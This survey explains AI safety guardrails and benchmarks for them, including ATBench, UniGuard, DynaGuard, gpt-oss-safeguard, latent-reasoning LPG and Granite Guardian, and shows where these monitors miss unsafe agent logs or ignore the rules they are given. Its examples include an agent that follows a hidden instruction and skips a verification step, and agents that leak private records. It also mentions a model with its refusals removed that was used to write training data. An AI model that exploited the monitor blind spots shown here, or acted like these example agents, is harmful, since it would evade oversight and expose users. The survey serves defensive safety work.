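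They used a language model to write the logs from a plan that specified where the risk enters, how the agent fails and what harm follows. In one log, a hidden instruction leads the agent to skip a verification step and post an unchecked summary to the chat service Discord. They also wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so that a guardrail couldn't do well just by spotting an alarming topic. In some logs, the danger enters early but takes effect only several turns later. Five reviewers then audited all the logs and corrected five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

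Guardrails built for chats missed nearly all of the unsafe logs. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of them and Qwen3Guard caught 0.4%. When Llama Guard 3 flagged a log, it was right 86% of the time, but it flagged so few that its F1 was 7.3 out of 100. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) found that its F1 averaged 72.1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model released in March 2026, did best on ATBench, with an F1 of 76.7 and an accuracy of 73.7%.

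Training a guardrail on agents' logs helps, but the benefit doesn't fully carry over from one set of logs to another. AgentDoG, a guardrail made for such logs, was 91.8% accurate on the older R-Judge benchmark and 64.0% on ATBench. Some of that drop is probably because ATBench's cases are harder, with logs about eight times as long and far more tools. This makes the result harder to interpret than that of the RAG study, where the query stayed the same and only the text around it changed.

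Because a language model wrote ATBench's logs, they may also differ from those of real agents. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference is not too serious. They trained a small model on 2,000 more logs made the same way, and its accuracy on R-Judge, which they describe as a collection of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. A follow-up, *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), adapts the method to those two agent systems by adjusting the risk categories and keeping the rest of the process.

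### UniGuard: training on one case in five formats

Developers could train a separate guardrail for each format, but an operator would then have to run and maintain all of them. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues proposed training one guardrail on the same case in several formats. Suppose the case is someone trying to get a customer's home address without any right to it. It could appear in five ways:

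- As a prompt, a user asks for the address.
- As a response, the base model gives it out.
- As a conversation, the user starts with questions about an order and works round to the address.
- As an agent's log, the agent looks up the customer's record and e-mails it to someone whose identity it never checked.
- As a multi-agent log, one agent retrieves the record, a second overlooks a privacy warning and a third sends the message.

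The researchers took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and had a language model write the conversations and logs. They used a model with its refusals removed because an ordinary one might have declined to write harmful examples. The resulting training set had 8,482 examples, about 71% of them logs.

The versions are only loosely "the same case", because they share a theme and a verdict but don't always describe the same event. The instructions told the language model to keep the original's verdict, type of failure and difficulty, but to write a "new safety case" without copying its content. In one published example, the agent's log is unsafe because the agent picks a malicious tool, while the matching multi-agent log is unsafe because a reviewing agent ignores a privacy flag.

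The researchers then trained a version of Qwen3Guard with 600 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and UniGuard's loss has three parts.

The classification loss penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of an example, then

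classification loss = −log p, averaged over the examples

The training loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when it gives that label a probability of 0.1. Classifiers are usually trained this way, but it lets the model learn separate cues for each format, such as violent words in prompts and the names of certain tools in logs. Those cues may be useless in a format the model has never processed.

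The contrastive loss is meant to prevent this. The model converts each example into a vector z of length 1, and the product of two vectors, z·z′, measures how similar they are, from −1 to 1. For each example, the positives are other versions of the same case with the same label, and the negatives are the other examples in the batch. With one positive, the loss for example i is

contrastive loss = −log [exp(zᵢ·z₊/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)]

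Here z₊ is the positive's vector, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. If there are several positives, the model averages their losses. The constant τ is 0.07, which is small enough to magnify differences in similarity. Suppose there is one negative, and the positive has a similarity of 0.8. If the negative has a similarity of 0.6, the fraction is about 0.95 and the loss is 0.06. If the negative also has a similarity of 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training to reduce this loss therefore moves versions of a case closer together and other cases further away.

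This worked on held-out cases from the same dataset. Before training, an example's nearest neighbor belonged to the same case 3.0% of the time. This rose to 43.1% after training with all three losses, but only to 18.1% without the contrastive loss.

The third part, the asymmetric calibration loss, is meant to stop the model from being more confident than it should be. Let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case. Let r be the average probability that it gives to the correct label on the other versions. With the researchers' settings, the loss is

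calibration loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

The first term penalises overconfidence and the second penalises underconfidence. Neither penalises gaps of up to 0.05. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because nobody reviews a confident mistake.

Suppose a case is unsafe, and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 when it reads the agent's log and 0.60 when it reads the prompt. For the log, c is 0.95 and r is 0.60. The gap of 0.35 exceeds the margin by 0.30, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. For the prompt, c is 0.60 and r is 0.95, and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009. Training treats r as a fixed target, so it lowers the confidence on the log and raises it on the prompt.

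Because r depends only on the other versions, the calibration loss can penalize a correct verdict and not a wrong one. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.05 on the log and 0.95 on the prompt. It is 95% confident in the wrong verdict on the log, but r for the log is also 0.95, so the log gets no calibration penalty. The prompt, which the model got right, gets a penalty of 0.2 × 0.85², or about 0.14. The classification loss for the log is still high, at about 3.0. But the calibration loss on its own measures only whether the model's verdicts agree across formats, which is a rough guide to whether a particular verdict is right.

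The total loss is the classification loss, plus 0.3 times the contrastive loss, plus the calibration loss.

### How much of UniGuard's gain is real

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, three benchmarks whose interfaces did not appear in its training. The last two require the guardrail to apply a written policy. On average, UniGuard's F1 was 45.12 points higher than that of the model they started from, and its calibration error was 35.41 points lower.

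The starting model flagged so little that its F1 scores were close to zero on two of the three benchmarks, so even a very large F1 gain could come just from flagging more. The score for flagging everything, calculated from each benchmark's share of harmful items, is again a useful comparison. That share is 42.4% for PolicyGuardBench, according to *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025). For DynaBench, *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 267 violations in 543 examples.

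| Benchmark | Share harmful | F1 of starting model | F1 of UniGuard | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 49.7% | 9.8 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42.4% | 4.3 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| DynaBench | 49.2% | 56.7 | 74.9 | 65.9 |
| Average | | 23.6 | 68.7 | 64.0 |

A program that flagged every item would have scored about 40 points higher than the starting model. UniGuard beat that program by 9.0 points on DynaBench and 5.2 on PolicyGuardBench, but did no better on ATBench.

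F1 can be very misleading here. In results from Wen and colleagues on PolicyGuardBench, neither Llama Guard 3 nor Llama Guard 2 could tell violations from non-violations, yet their F1 scores differed by 59 points. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.5 with an accuracy of 42%, which is what a guardrail would get by calling nearly everything a violation. Llama Guard 2 called almost nothing a violation and scored 0.2 with an accuracy of 58%.

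The tie on ATBench doesn't prove that UniGuard flags everything. ShieldAgent, another guardrail for agents, has a similar F1 of 67.7 on the same logs but an accuracy of 62.5%, well above chance. Precision and recall would show whether UniGuard flags everything, but its main results include only F1 and calibration error.

Some indirect evidence suggests that UniGuard can tell safe logs from unsafe ones. The researchers tested a policy of accepting its verdict only when its confidence was above a threshold, and leaving the other cases to a person or a stronger model. On ATBench, UniGuard decided 73% of the logs under this policy, with an F1 of 75.0. Flagging all of these logs would give the same F1 only if 60% of them were unsafe, and selecting such a group would itself take some ability to tell safe logs from unsafe ones.

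Other results are less encouraging. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of UniGuard scored 67.1 and 66.8 on ATBench, and removing the prompts, the responses or the conversations from the training data left the score between 66.0 and 66.3. All of these scores are within a point of the score for flagging everything. The researchers conclude that the structure of the training data matters more than model size. That may be true, but guardrails that flagged nearly every log would produce the same pattern.

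The test of the contrastive loss has a similar weakness. When the loss was removed, average F1 fell by 20.5 points, and F1 on ATBench fell to 42.6. A guardrail can score below the flag-everything baseline and still be better at telling cases apart, because it might flag fewer items and be right about a larger share of them. The contrastive loss clearly changed UniGuard's behaviour, but F1 can't show how much of the change came from telling cases apart better and how much from flagging more often.

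UniGuard also seems to match GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, which scored 66.5 on ATBench in the same tests. But Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 at 71.8 on ATBench, so the tie may depend on how the researchers prompted GPT-5.2.

The improvement in calibration is better supported. Average calibration error fell from 43.4 to 7.9 points. When the researchers removed the calibration loss, the error was 30.0 and F1 barely changed, so this loss accounts for most of the improvement. With the calibration loss, an operator would have to send about 270 of every 1,000 ATBench logs to a person, compared with about 660 without it. However, the guardrail is less accurate on the cases it decides itself, with an F1 of 75.0 compared with 87.5 without the calibration loss.

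Even so, a guardrail with low calibration error can still be bad at telling safe content from unsafe. On a test set that is half unsafe, a guardrail that flagged everything with 50% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated. An operator may also get much of the benefit without retraining the guardrail this way. Thermometer, an existing method that trains a second model to adjust the confidence scores afterwards, reached an average error of about 10 points.

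ATBench is also only partly an "unseen interface", because UniGuard trained on almost 6,000 agent and multi-agent logs and only the layout of ATBench's logs was new. The training data covers 14 kinds of failure, including acting without approval, choosing an unsafe tool and trusting a tool's output too readily, and ATBench has close equivalents of all three. Pham and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and they don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new tools, policies or areas of harm. A stricter test would leave all logs out of the training data. When Pham and colleagues removed only the single-agent logs, the score on ATBench fell to 62.4.

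UniGuard did about as well as before on ordinary prompts and responses, even though retraining a model for a new task often makes it worse at the old one. Across eight tests, its F1 fell by 0.35 points on average, with no change much larger than one point, and its calibration error was almost the same. But six of the eight tests come from the same datasets as the training cases, so they are a fairly weak check.

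### Overfitting to public benchmarks

A guardrail can also fail when the format stays the same and only the wording is new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety classifiers. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on newly written ones.

One explanation is overfitting, where a model learns features of particular data that don't hold elsewhere. Public benchmarks make this easy because their prompts are online and can end up in a classifier's training data. Developers who choose between versions of a classifier by benchmark score will also favour whichever version suits those benchmarks. Young suggests that contamination of the training data may be responsible, but did not examine that data.

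Overfitting probably does not explain the whole gap. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public set included several hundred harmless ones. A classifier that tends to label prompts "safe" would lose accuracy on the new prompts even if it had memorised nothing. The new prompts may also have been harder. But another classifier, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points between the two sets, so whatever made the new prompts difficult did not affect every classifier equally.

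A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how a guardrail will handle requests its developers have never encountered. An operator can get better evidence by testing the guardrail on recent cases from its own traffic, labelled by people and kept private. Testing each case in every format the system uses would also show the flip rate, which is how often the guardrail's verdict changes with the format, such as when it flags a harmful request in a chat but misses the same request in a log.

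## Guardrails that read the rules at run time

A safety classifier with a fixed list of harms can catch only those harms, but many applications have rules about things that are harmless elsewhere. For example, a hotel chatbot might tell a customer who cancelled a week before arrival, "I've cancelled your booking and refunded £180 to your card." This message is fine at a hotel that refunds any booking cancelled at least 48 hours ahead, but it breaks the rules at one where only staff may issue refunds.

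Suppose one hotel's policy allows a message about refunds and another hotel's policy forbids it. A classifier trained to detect violence, hate and crime would pass the message at both hotels. Adding a "refunds" category doesn't help, because the classifier would then flag the message at both. The right verdict depends on the hotel's policy, so the guardrail needs the policy as part of its input.

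Such mistakes can be expensive. Hoover and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal's ruling that Air Canada was responsible for refunds its chatbot had wrongly offered. A fixed taxonomy can also be too strict, for example by blocking anatomical terms in a medical application.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train an ordinary classifier on thousands of examples labeled according to a policy, without giving it the policy itself. The classifier has to infer the rules from the examples, so developers have to retrain it if the rules change. A policy-conditioned guardrail receives the written policy along with each case, so an operator can change the rules by editing the text.

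### DynaGuard: training on thousands of invented policies

DynaGuard is a family of small policy-conditioned guardrails from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One. To create the training data, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined rules into 40,000 policies, most only a few rules long, and had language models write a conversation for each. In some conversations the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

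Judging a conversation against a long policy is hard even for a large model, so the researchers had GPT-4o check one rule at a time. If the chatbot broke any rule, the whole conversation counted as a violation. DynaGuard has to judge the conversation against all the rules at once.

In the first stage of training, the model learned from 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets, using the standard classification loss with the rules included in the input. A third of the examples also included written reasoning. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, in which the model wrote several answers to each case and training made the better ones more likely. The finished guardrail can either reason first or give its verdict immediately.

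The researchers tested it on DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with a median of ten rules each. None of the test rules appears in the training data.

| | F1 on DynaBench | Average F1 on six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| DynaGuard-8B, immediate verdict | 72.5 | 79.6 |
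| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |

Llama Guard 3 did very badly even though the researchers gave it the rules as a custom category. GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that reasons before answering, did little better, so reasoning alone is not enough. Flagging every conversation would score 65.9, so DynaGuard's lead over the better general-purpose models is less impressive than its lead over Llama Guard.

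Training data made a large difference in a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B. The model scored 33.3 on DynaBench after training on safety data alone and 75.4 after training on policy data alone. The policy data contained no list of harms, but it also raised the model's score on WildGuard, an ordinary safety benchmark, from 41.0 to 68.0. Mixing in safety data raised the WildGuard score further, to 74.5, but lowered the DynaBench score to 71.8.

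DynaGuard's explanations can also help the base model correct its answers. Hoover and colleagues paired DynaGuard with Ministral-8B on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as limits on an answer's length or format. When DynaGuard found a violation, Ministral received the explanation and tried again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guardrails produced no improvement.

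An operator could skip the guardrail and put the policy in the base model's prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for agents on 254 scenarios held out of training. The trained guardrail reduced the attack success rate by 40–44% relative to the prompt alone and rejected fewer legitimate actions. Every violation involved a tool the agent was allowed to use, so the guardrail couldn't succeed just by blocking certain tools.

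### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning through the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it trained from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. The operator supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

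OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdict was right under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model. Safety Reasoner had the highest score, 52.2%.

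These percentages can be low even if most individual verdicts were right. If a guardrail were right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only 46% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. The result still matters to an operator who wants one model to enforce many policies, because an error on any of them can block a legitimate request or let a violation through.

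OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. A model that reads the policy at run time is most useful when the rules change often or the operator has few examples. Its written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy, so it needs some caution.

### Latent Policy Guardrails: reasoning without words

Written reasoning is slow because the model has to produce it one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a long vector of numbers called a hidden state, uses it to choose a token, and feeds that token back in as the next input. In May, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) proposed Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), which uses a small added network to convert the hidden state directly into the next input. The model can then carry information forward without writing tokens.

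Training works as follows:

1. The researchers collected about 40,000 cases from policy and safety datasets, including DynaBench's training set. They paired each case with four to ten rules in random order, so that the model couldn't rely on a rule's position in the list.
2. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the correct verdict for each case. It wrote an explanation in three parts, covering what the user wanted, which rules were relevant, and the verdict. It also wrote a short summary of each of the first two parts.
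3. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to replace the first two parts with ten hidden steps, four for the user's intent and six for the rules. It still writes the verdict in words.

The training loss combines four penalties:

loss = 2 × verdict + 10 × distillation + written reasoning + 0.5 × summary

The verdict penalty is again the classification loss. For the distillation penalty, the model also processes the full written explanation, and training compares its hidden states in the two runs, mainly just before the verdict. This trains the ten hidden steps to leave the model in the state it would have reached by reading the explanation. The written-reasoning penalty preserves the model's ability to reason in words. The summary penalty is high when the model can't reconstruct the summaries from the hidden steps, which encourages those steps to retain the user's intent and the relevant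 rules.

When Hotel B's chatbot announces the refund, LPG processes the hotel's rules and the message. It then takes the four steps about intent and the six about the rules, without producing any text. Finally, it writes something like "unsafe, policy 2", and a simple program extracts the verdict and the rule number. Staff can look up rule 2, but they can't read the reasoning that led to it.

Removing the main part of the distillation penalty cut accuracy by almost 20 points. The hidden steps made a smaller difference. On a modified version of DynaBench, LPG was 72.2% accurate with ten steps and 68.1% with none.

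LPG took 0.75 seconds per case on average, about an eleventh of the 8.4 seconds that Qwen3-4B took with written reasoning. DynaGuard-4B was faster still, at 0.23 seconds. LPG's average accuracy across two benchmarks was 84.5%, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B, the next best. Almost all of that lead comes from GuardSet-X, where LPG had trained on other examples from the same dataset and scored 96.9%. On the modified DynaBench, LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by 0.4 points.

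### Reading a rule or recognising a familiar one

A policy-conditioned guardrail can reach the right verdict by interpreting the rule it is given or by recognising behaviour that such rules usually forbid. A guardrail that has learned that chatbots shouldn't give refunds would be right about Hotel B but wrong about Hotel A.

Li, Zhao and Xiao tested whether guardrails' verdicts depend on the rules they are given. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning, but DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. With the whole policy deleted, the models judged almost every conversation safe. DynaGuard's verdict therefore depends on having some rules in the input, but often not on the rule that was broken. Changing the order of the rules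 also lowered its accuracy on GuardSet-X from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order doesn't affect the correct verdict.

These failures are striking, but the researchers were building a rival guardrail and did not report how often LPG passes the same deletion test. Their modified DynaBench includes some similar cases. They shuffled half of the policies and, for 30% of the violating conversations, deleted the rules that had been broken. About two thirds of the cases were then safe, so LPG's accuracy of 72.2% is only modestly better than the roughly 66% a guardrail would get by labelling every case safe.

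The original DynaBench can't fully distinguish a guardrail that reads the rules from one that has learned what businesses tend to forbid. Its rules are new to the guardrail, which is a strength, but each conversation normally comes with one policy, so a guardrail could do fairly well without reading it.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. It draws more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and education. Language models wrote more than 100,000 examples, including ones that break each rule and harmless ones on the same topic. GuardSet-X appears to be the same dataset under another name.

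Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails and found that performance varied widely between domains. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 65.9 on online communities but only 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored 90.4 on finance and 63.8 on computer code. This is good evidence that general-purpose guardrails have gaps in specialised fields. But the harmless examples have different text from the harmful ones, so a guardrail could tell them apart without using the rule.

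PolicyGuardBench makes that harder. Wen and colleagues made 59,997 pairs from 733 logs of web agents and 2,195 rules. The same log can comply with one rule and break another, so a guardrail that ignores the rule can't get both right. Some violations also build up over several steps, as when an agent buys items that each cost less than $200 but together cost more. However, some pairs combine a log with a randomly chosen rule that it doesn't break. A guardrail could often classify these correctly just by detecting that the rule is barely related to the log.

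Wen and colleagues separated the logs into training and test sets but did not separate the rules, so a guardrail trained on the benchmark may have already been trained on the rules in the test. This is less of a problem for LPG and DynaGuard, which were not trained on the benchmark. LPG scored an F1 of 77.85 on it and DynaGuard-4B scored 77.02, both well above the 59.5 for flagging everything. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a guardrail, scored 87.77.

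The 0.83-point gap between LPG and DynaGuard is too small to show that hidden reasoning helps. People who relabelled 287 of the pairs disagreed with about one label in ten. LPG's figure is also identical to its average F1 on GuardSet-X and the modified DynaBench, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### The same image under familiar and unfamiliar rules

PolicyShiftBench, introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), comes closest to separating the two explanations. It pairs 265 images with different policies to create 2,000 test cases. For instance, a medical-education policy might allow nudity that a family-safety policy forbids. Half the cases use 16 policies of the kind the researchers' guardrail trained on, and the other half use 12 policies held out of training.

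To label the cases, three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. Because every policy uses the same facts about an image, the verdict can differ between policies only if their rules differ.

The researchers also introduced the Policy Shift Score. For each image and type of risk, they take every pair of cases with opposite correct verdicts:

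score = pairs with both verdicts right / all such pairs

They then average this over the images and types of risk. A guardrail that ignores the policy scores zero, because it gives both cases in a pair the same verdict. Flipping a coin would score 25% on average.

PolicyShiftGuard, their own guardrail, trained in two stages. It first learned from policies whose order and labels varied at random. It then trained on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, with an added loss:

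pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the gap between them that training aims for. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. If the model gives the image the same score under both policies, the loss is the full 1, however high that score is.

| | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Shift score, familiar | Shift score, held-out |
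|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage only | 87.8 | 57.9 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, both stages | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

GuardReasoner-VL has a respectable F1 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. F1 alone would hide this failure.

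PolicyShiftGuard's F1 falls by about 20 points on held-out policies. These cases don't seem to be harder in general, because Gemini did better on them than on the others and had a higher F1 there than PolicyShiftGuard. So a good part of PolicyShiftGuard's performance seems to come from familiarity with the rules it was trained on. But it also learned something about applying new rules, because its shift score on held-out policies is the highest of any model tested.

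The second stage of training explains some of that, since it lowered the shift score on familiar policies by about 9 points and raised it on held-out policies by about 13. The smaller 3B version showed no such gain on held-out policies, so the method may need a larger model. The test also covered only images and fairly short, structured policies in English.

Tests on text gave similar results. *AdaGuard* tests guardrails on AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 cases, mostly agent logs. Some are variants of the same case with only the policy changed. DynaGuard-8B was 80.1% accurate on DynaBench but 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-8B, trained on data like AdaptiveSafety, was 89.5% accurate there and 76.8% on DynaBench. Each model did much worse on the other's test, though the change from chats to logs probably explains part of DynaGuard's drop.

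| Test | New rules? | Same item with opposite verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Yes | Only in LPG's modified version |
| Poly-Guard | Not for LPG, which trained on it | No |
| PolicyGuardBench | Yes for LPG and DynaGuard | Yes, but some rules are irrelevant |
| PolicyShiftBench, held-out half | Yes | Yes |

An operator can run a small version of the last test by taking some real cases, editing one rule so that the right verdict changes, and counting how often the guardrail judges a case correctly under both versions of the rule.

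### Speed, wording and the work of writing policies

Reasoning through a policy takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model page, fits on a single H100, a high-end data-centre chip.

OpenAI reduces computation by using small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be risky and sending only that to Safety Reasoner. However, Safety Reasoner can't catch violations that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The classifiers therefore need very high recall, even if they flag many harmless items.

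How a policy is written also matters. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), recommends that each policy include instructions, definitions, criteria, and borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Each added policy lowers accuracy slightly.

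This makes it harder to paste in an existing rulebook. Hotel B's one-line ban on refunds would need a definition of a refund, a decision on whether vouchers count, and examples of permitted replies. Someone then has to test the draft on real conversations and revise it, or let software search for better wording within a set limit on errors. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for teen safety, a common need, but each company still has to supply its own refund rules.

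### How practitioners choose

In October 2026, ROOST and the company Musubi published a guide to choosing open safety models. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, summarise it as four questions: how accurate a model is on the operator's own policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can adjust it when the policy changes. Asking the first question is better than choosing by public benchmark, because the accuracy of DynaGuard and AdaGuard depends heavily on the test.

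The guide's second part is about routing, or deciding which model handles each case. It covers when to pass a case from a small model to a larger one, where to set the thresholds, when to involve a person, and when a single model is enough.

Operators no longer have to choose between a fast classifier with fixed categories and a slow model that reasons. Musubi's PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reads the operator's policy and scores several categories from 0 to 1 in one pass. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* introduces a 3-billion-parameter classifier, Shieldstral, that operators could consider if they also need to check images. Neither announcement gives test results, so operators would have to measure both models on their own cases.

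### When two clauses conflict

Even a guardrail that interprets every rule correctly can't resolve conflicts between them. Suppose Hotel B replaces its ban on refunds with two rules. The chatbot must immediately refund any booking that the hotel cancels, and it must never refund more than £100 without a manager's approval. The hotel then cancels a £180 booking at night, when no manager is available. The chatbot can't issue the immediate refund that the first rule requires without breaking the second.

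DynaGuard treats a conversation as a violation if it breaks any rule. When two rules contradict each other, as the bank's rules about account numbers do, the chatbot breaks one whatever it does, so the correct verdict is always "violation" and retrying can't help. LPG and AdaGuard list the rules that a case breaks, which would help staff find the conflict but wouldn't resolve it.

OpenAI advises policy writers in its guide to state which rule takes priority when two conflict. Hotel B could add that the £100 limit always applies, and the chatbot could then promise a refund once a manager approves it. But the hotel has to notice the conflict first, which gets harder as the policy grows. A policy with 20 rules has 190 pairs that might conflict, and some conflicts appear only in unusual cases like a late-night cancellation.

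A priority order also can't make a guardrail fair between groups. An operator could make equal error rates the policy's top priority, but the guardrail couldn't check that rule against a single message.

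## Many kinds of harm: one model, several experts, or detectors joined by logic

A hotel can write down most of what its chatbot must not do. A general-purpose assistant can go wrong in many more ways, from slurs and invented facts to stolen passwords, and these failures have little in common. An operator can use one model to check for all of them, send each case to specialised models, or run a detector for each kind of harm and combine the scores with logical rules.

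### One model with a list of criteria

Granite Guardian is a safety classifier that also checks for several problems unrelated to harmful content. IBM released version 4.1, which has 8 billion parameters, in April 2026 to replace version 3.3. IBM's later announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, introduces new language and speech models but no new Guardian, so 4.1 appears to be the current version.

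According to the model's documentation, IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the operator's software adds a block to the end of the conversation with a criterion in plain English. The model answers "yes" if the last message meets the criterion and "no" if it doesn't, with or without written reasoning first. Some of the ready-made criteria cover harm, such as violence, profanity, social bias and attempts to get around safeguards. Others cover answers based on retrieved documents, including whether the documents support the answer's claims.

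Another criterion covers faulty tool calls. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The agent picks the right tool but labels the video's number "video_id", when the tool expects "aweme_id". The call is wrong but contains nothing harmful, so a classifier trained only on harmful text would probably miss it.

Each run produces a single yes or no, so an operator who wants separate verdicts on ten criteria has to run the model ten times, and the false positives add up as they do with ten stacked filters. Combining all ten into one criterion would take less computation, but a "yes" wouldn't show which of them the message met. IBM recommends the model for uses such as monitoring and spot checks, where moderate speed is enough, and suggests a much smaller model for detecting hateful and abusive language when speed matters more.

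IBM compared the two versions, and the results here are from runs without written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" cases and its accuracy on the "no" cases, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Measure | Version 3.3 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Answers the documents don't support | Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.760 |
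| Faulty tool calls | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Custom criteria (IFEval) | Balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |

Version 3.3 did worse than guessing on the custom criteria, rules such as "wrap the whole response in quotation marks". The general-purpose model underneath version 4.1 scored only 0.569 when IBM prompted it with the same criteria, so most of the improvement comes from the Guardian training. The overall score on harmful content dropped slightly, but scores on individual test sets changed more. F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.79 on one public test set, BeaverTails, and rose from 0.77 to 0.83 on OpenAI's. Writing out its reasoning lowered version 4.1's score on three of the four tests.

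A model that handles several tasks can get worse at one of them while its main score barely changes. IBM reported that cutting an earlier Granite Guardian from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion made it 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy. In the results published with version 4.1, the 5-billion-parameter version 3.2 nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter version 3.1 on harmful content, at 0.78 against 0.79, but scores lower on unsupported answers, at 0.665 against 0.709.

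IBM does not present either design as the only right one. Its *Granite Guardian Library* offers four add-ons for a smaller language model, each developed for its own task, though one of them still covers most of the criteria above.

### GuardZoo: fifteen categories in one benchmark

Comparing one model with several specialists requires a test that covers many kinds of harm and labels them consistently. Most public datasets cover a few kinds each and use different names for them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine of these datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples with 15 categories of harm. The samples include single prompts, conversations and agents' logs, and about half are unsafe.

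The researchers relabelled every sample. Three language models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a verdict and, for unsafe samples, a list of categories. The researchers accepted the label if all three models agreed on both, which happened for 20,133 samples. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

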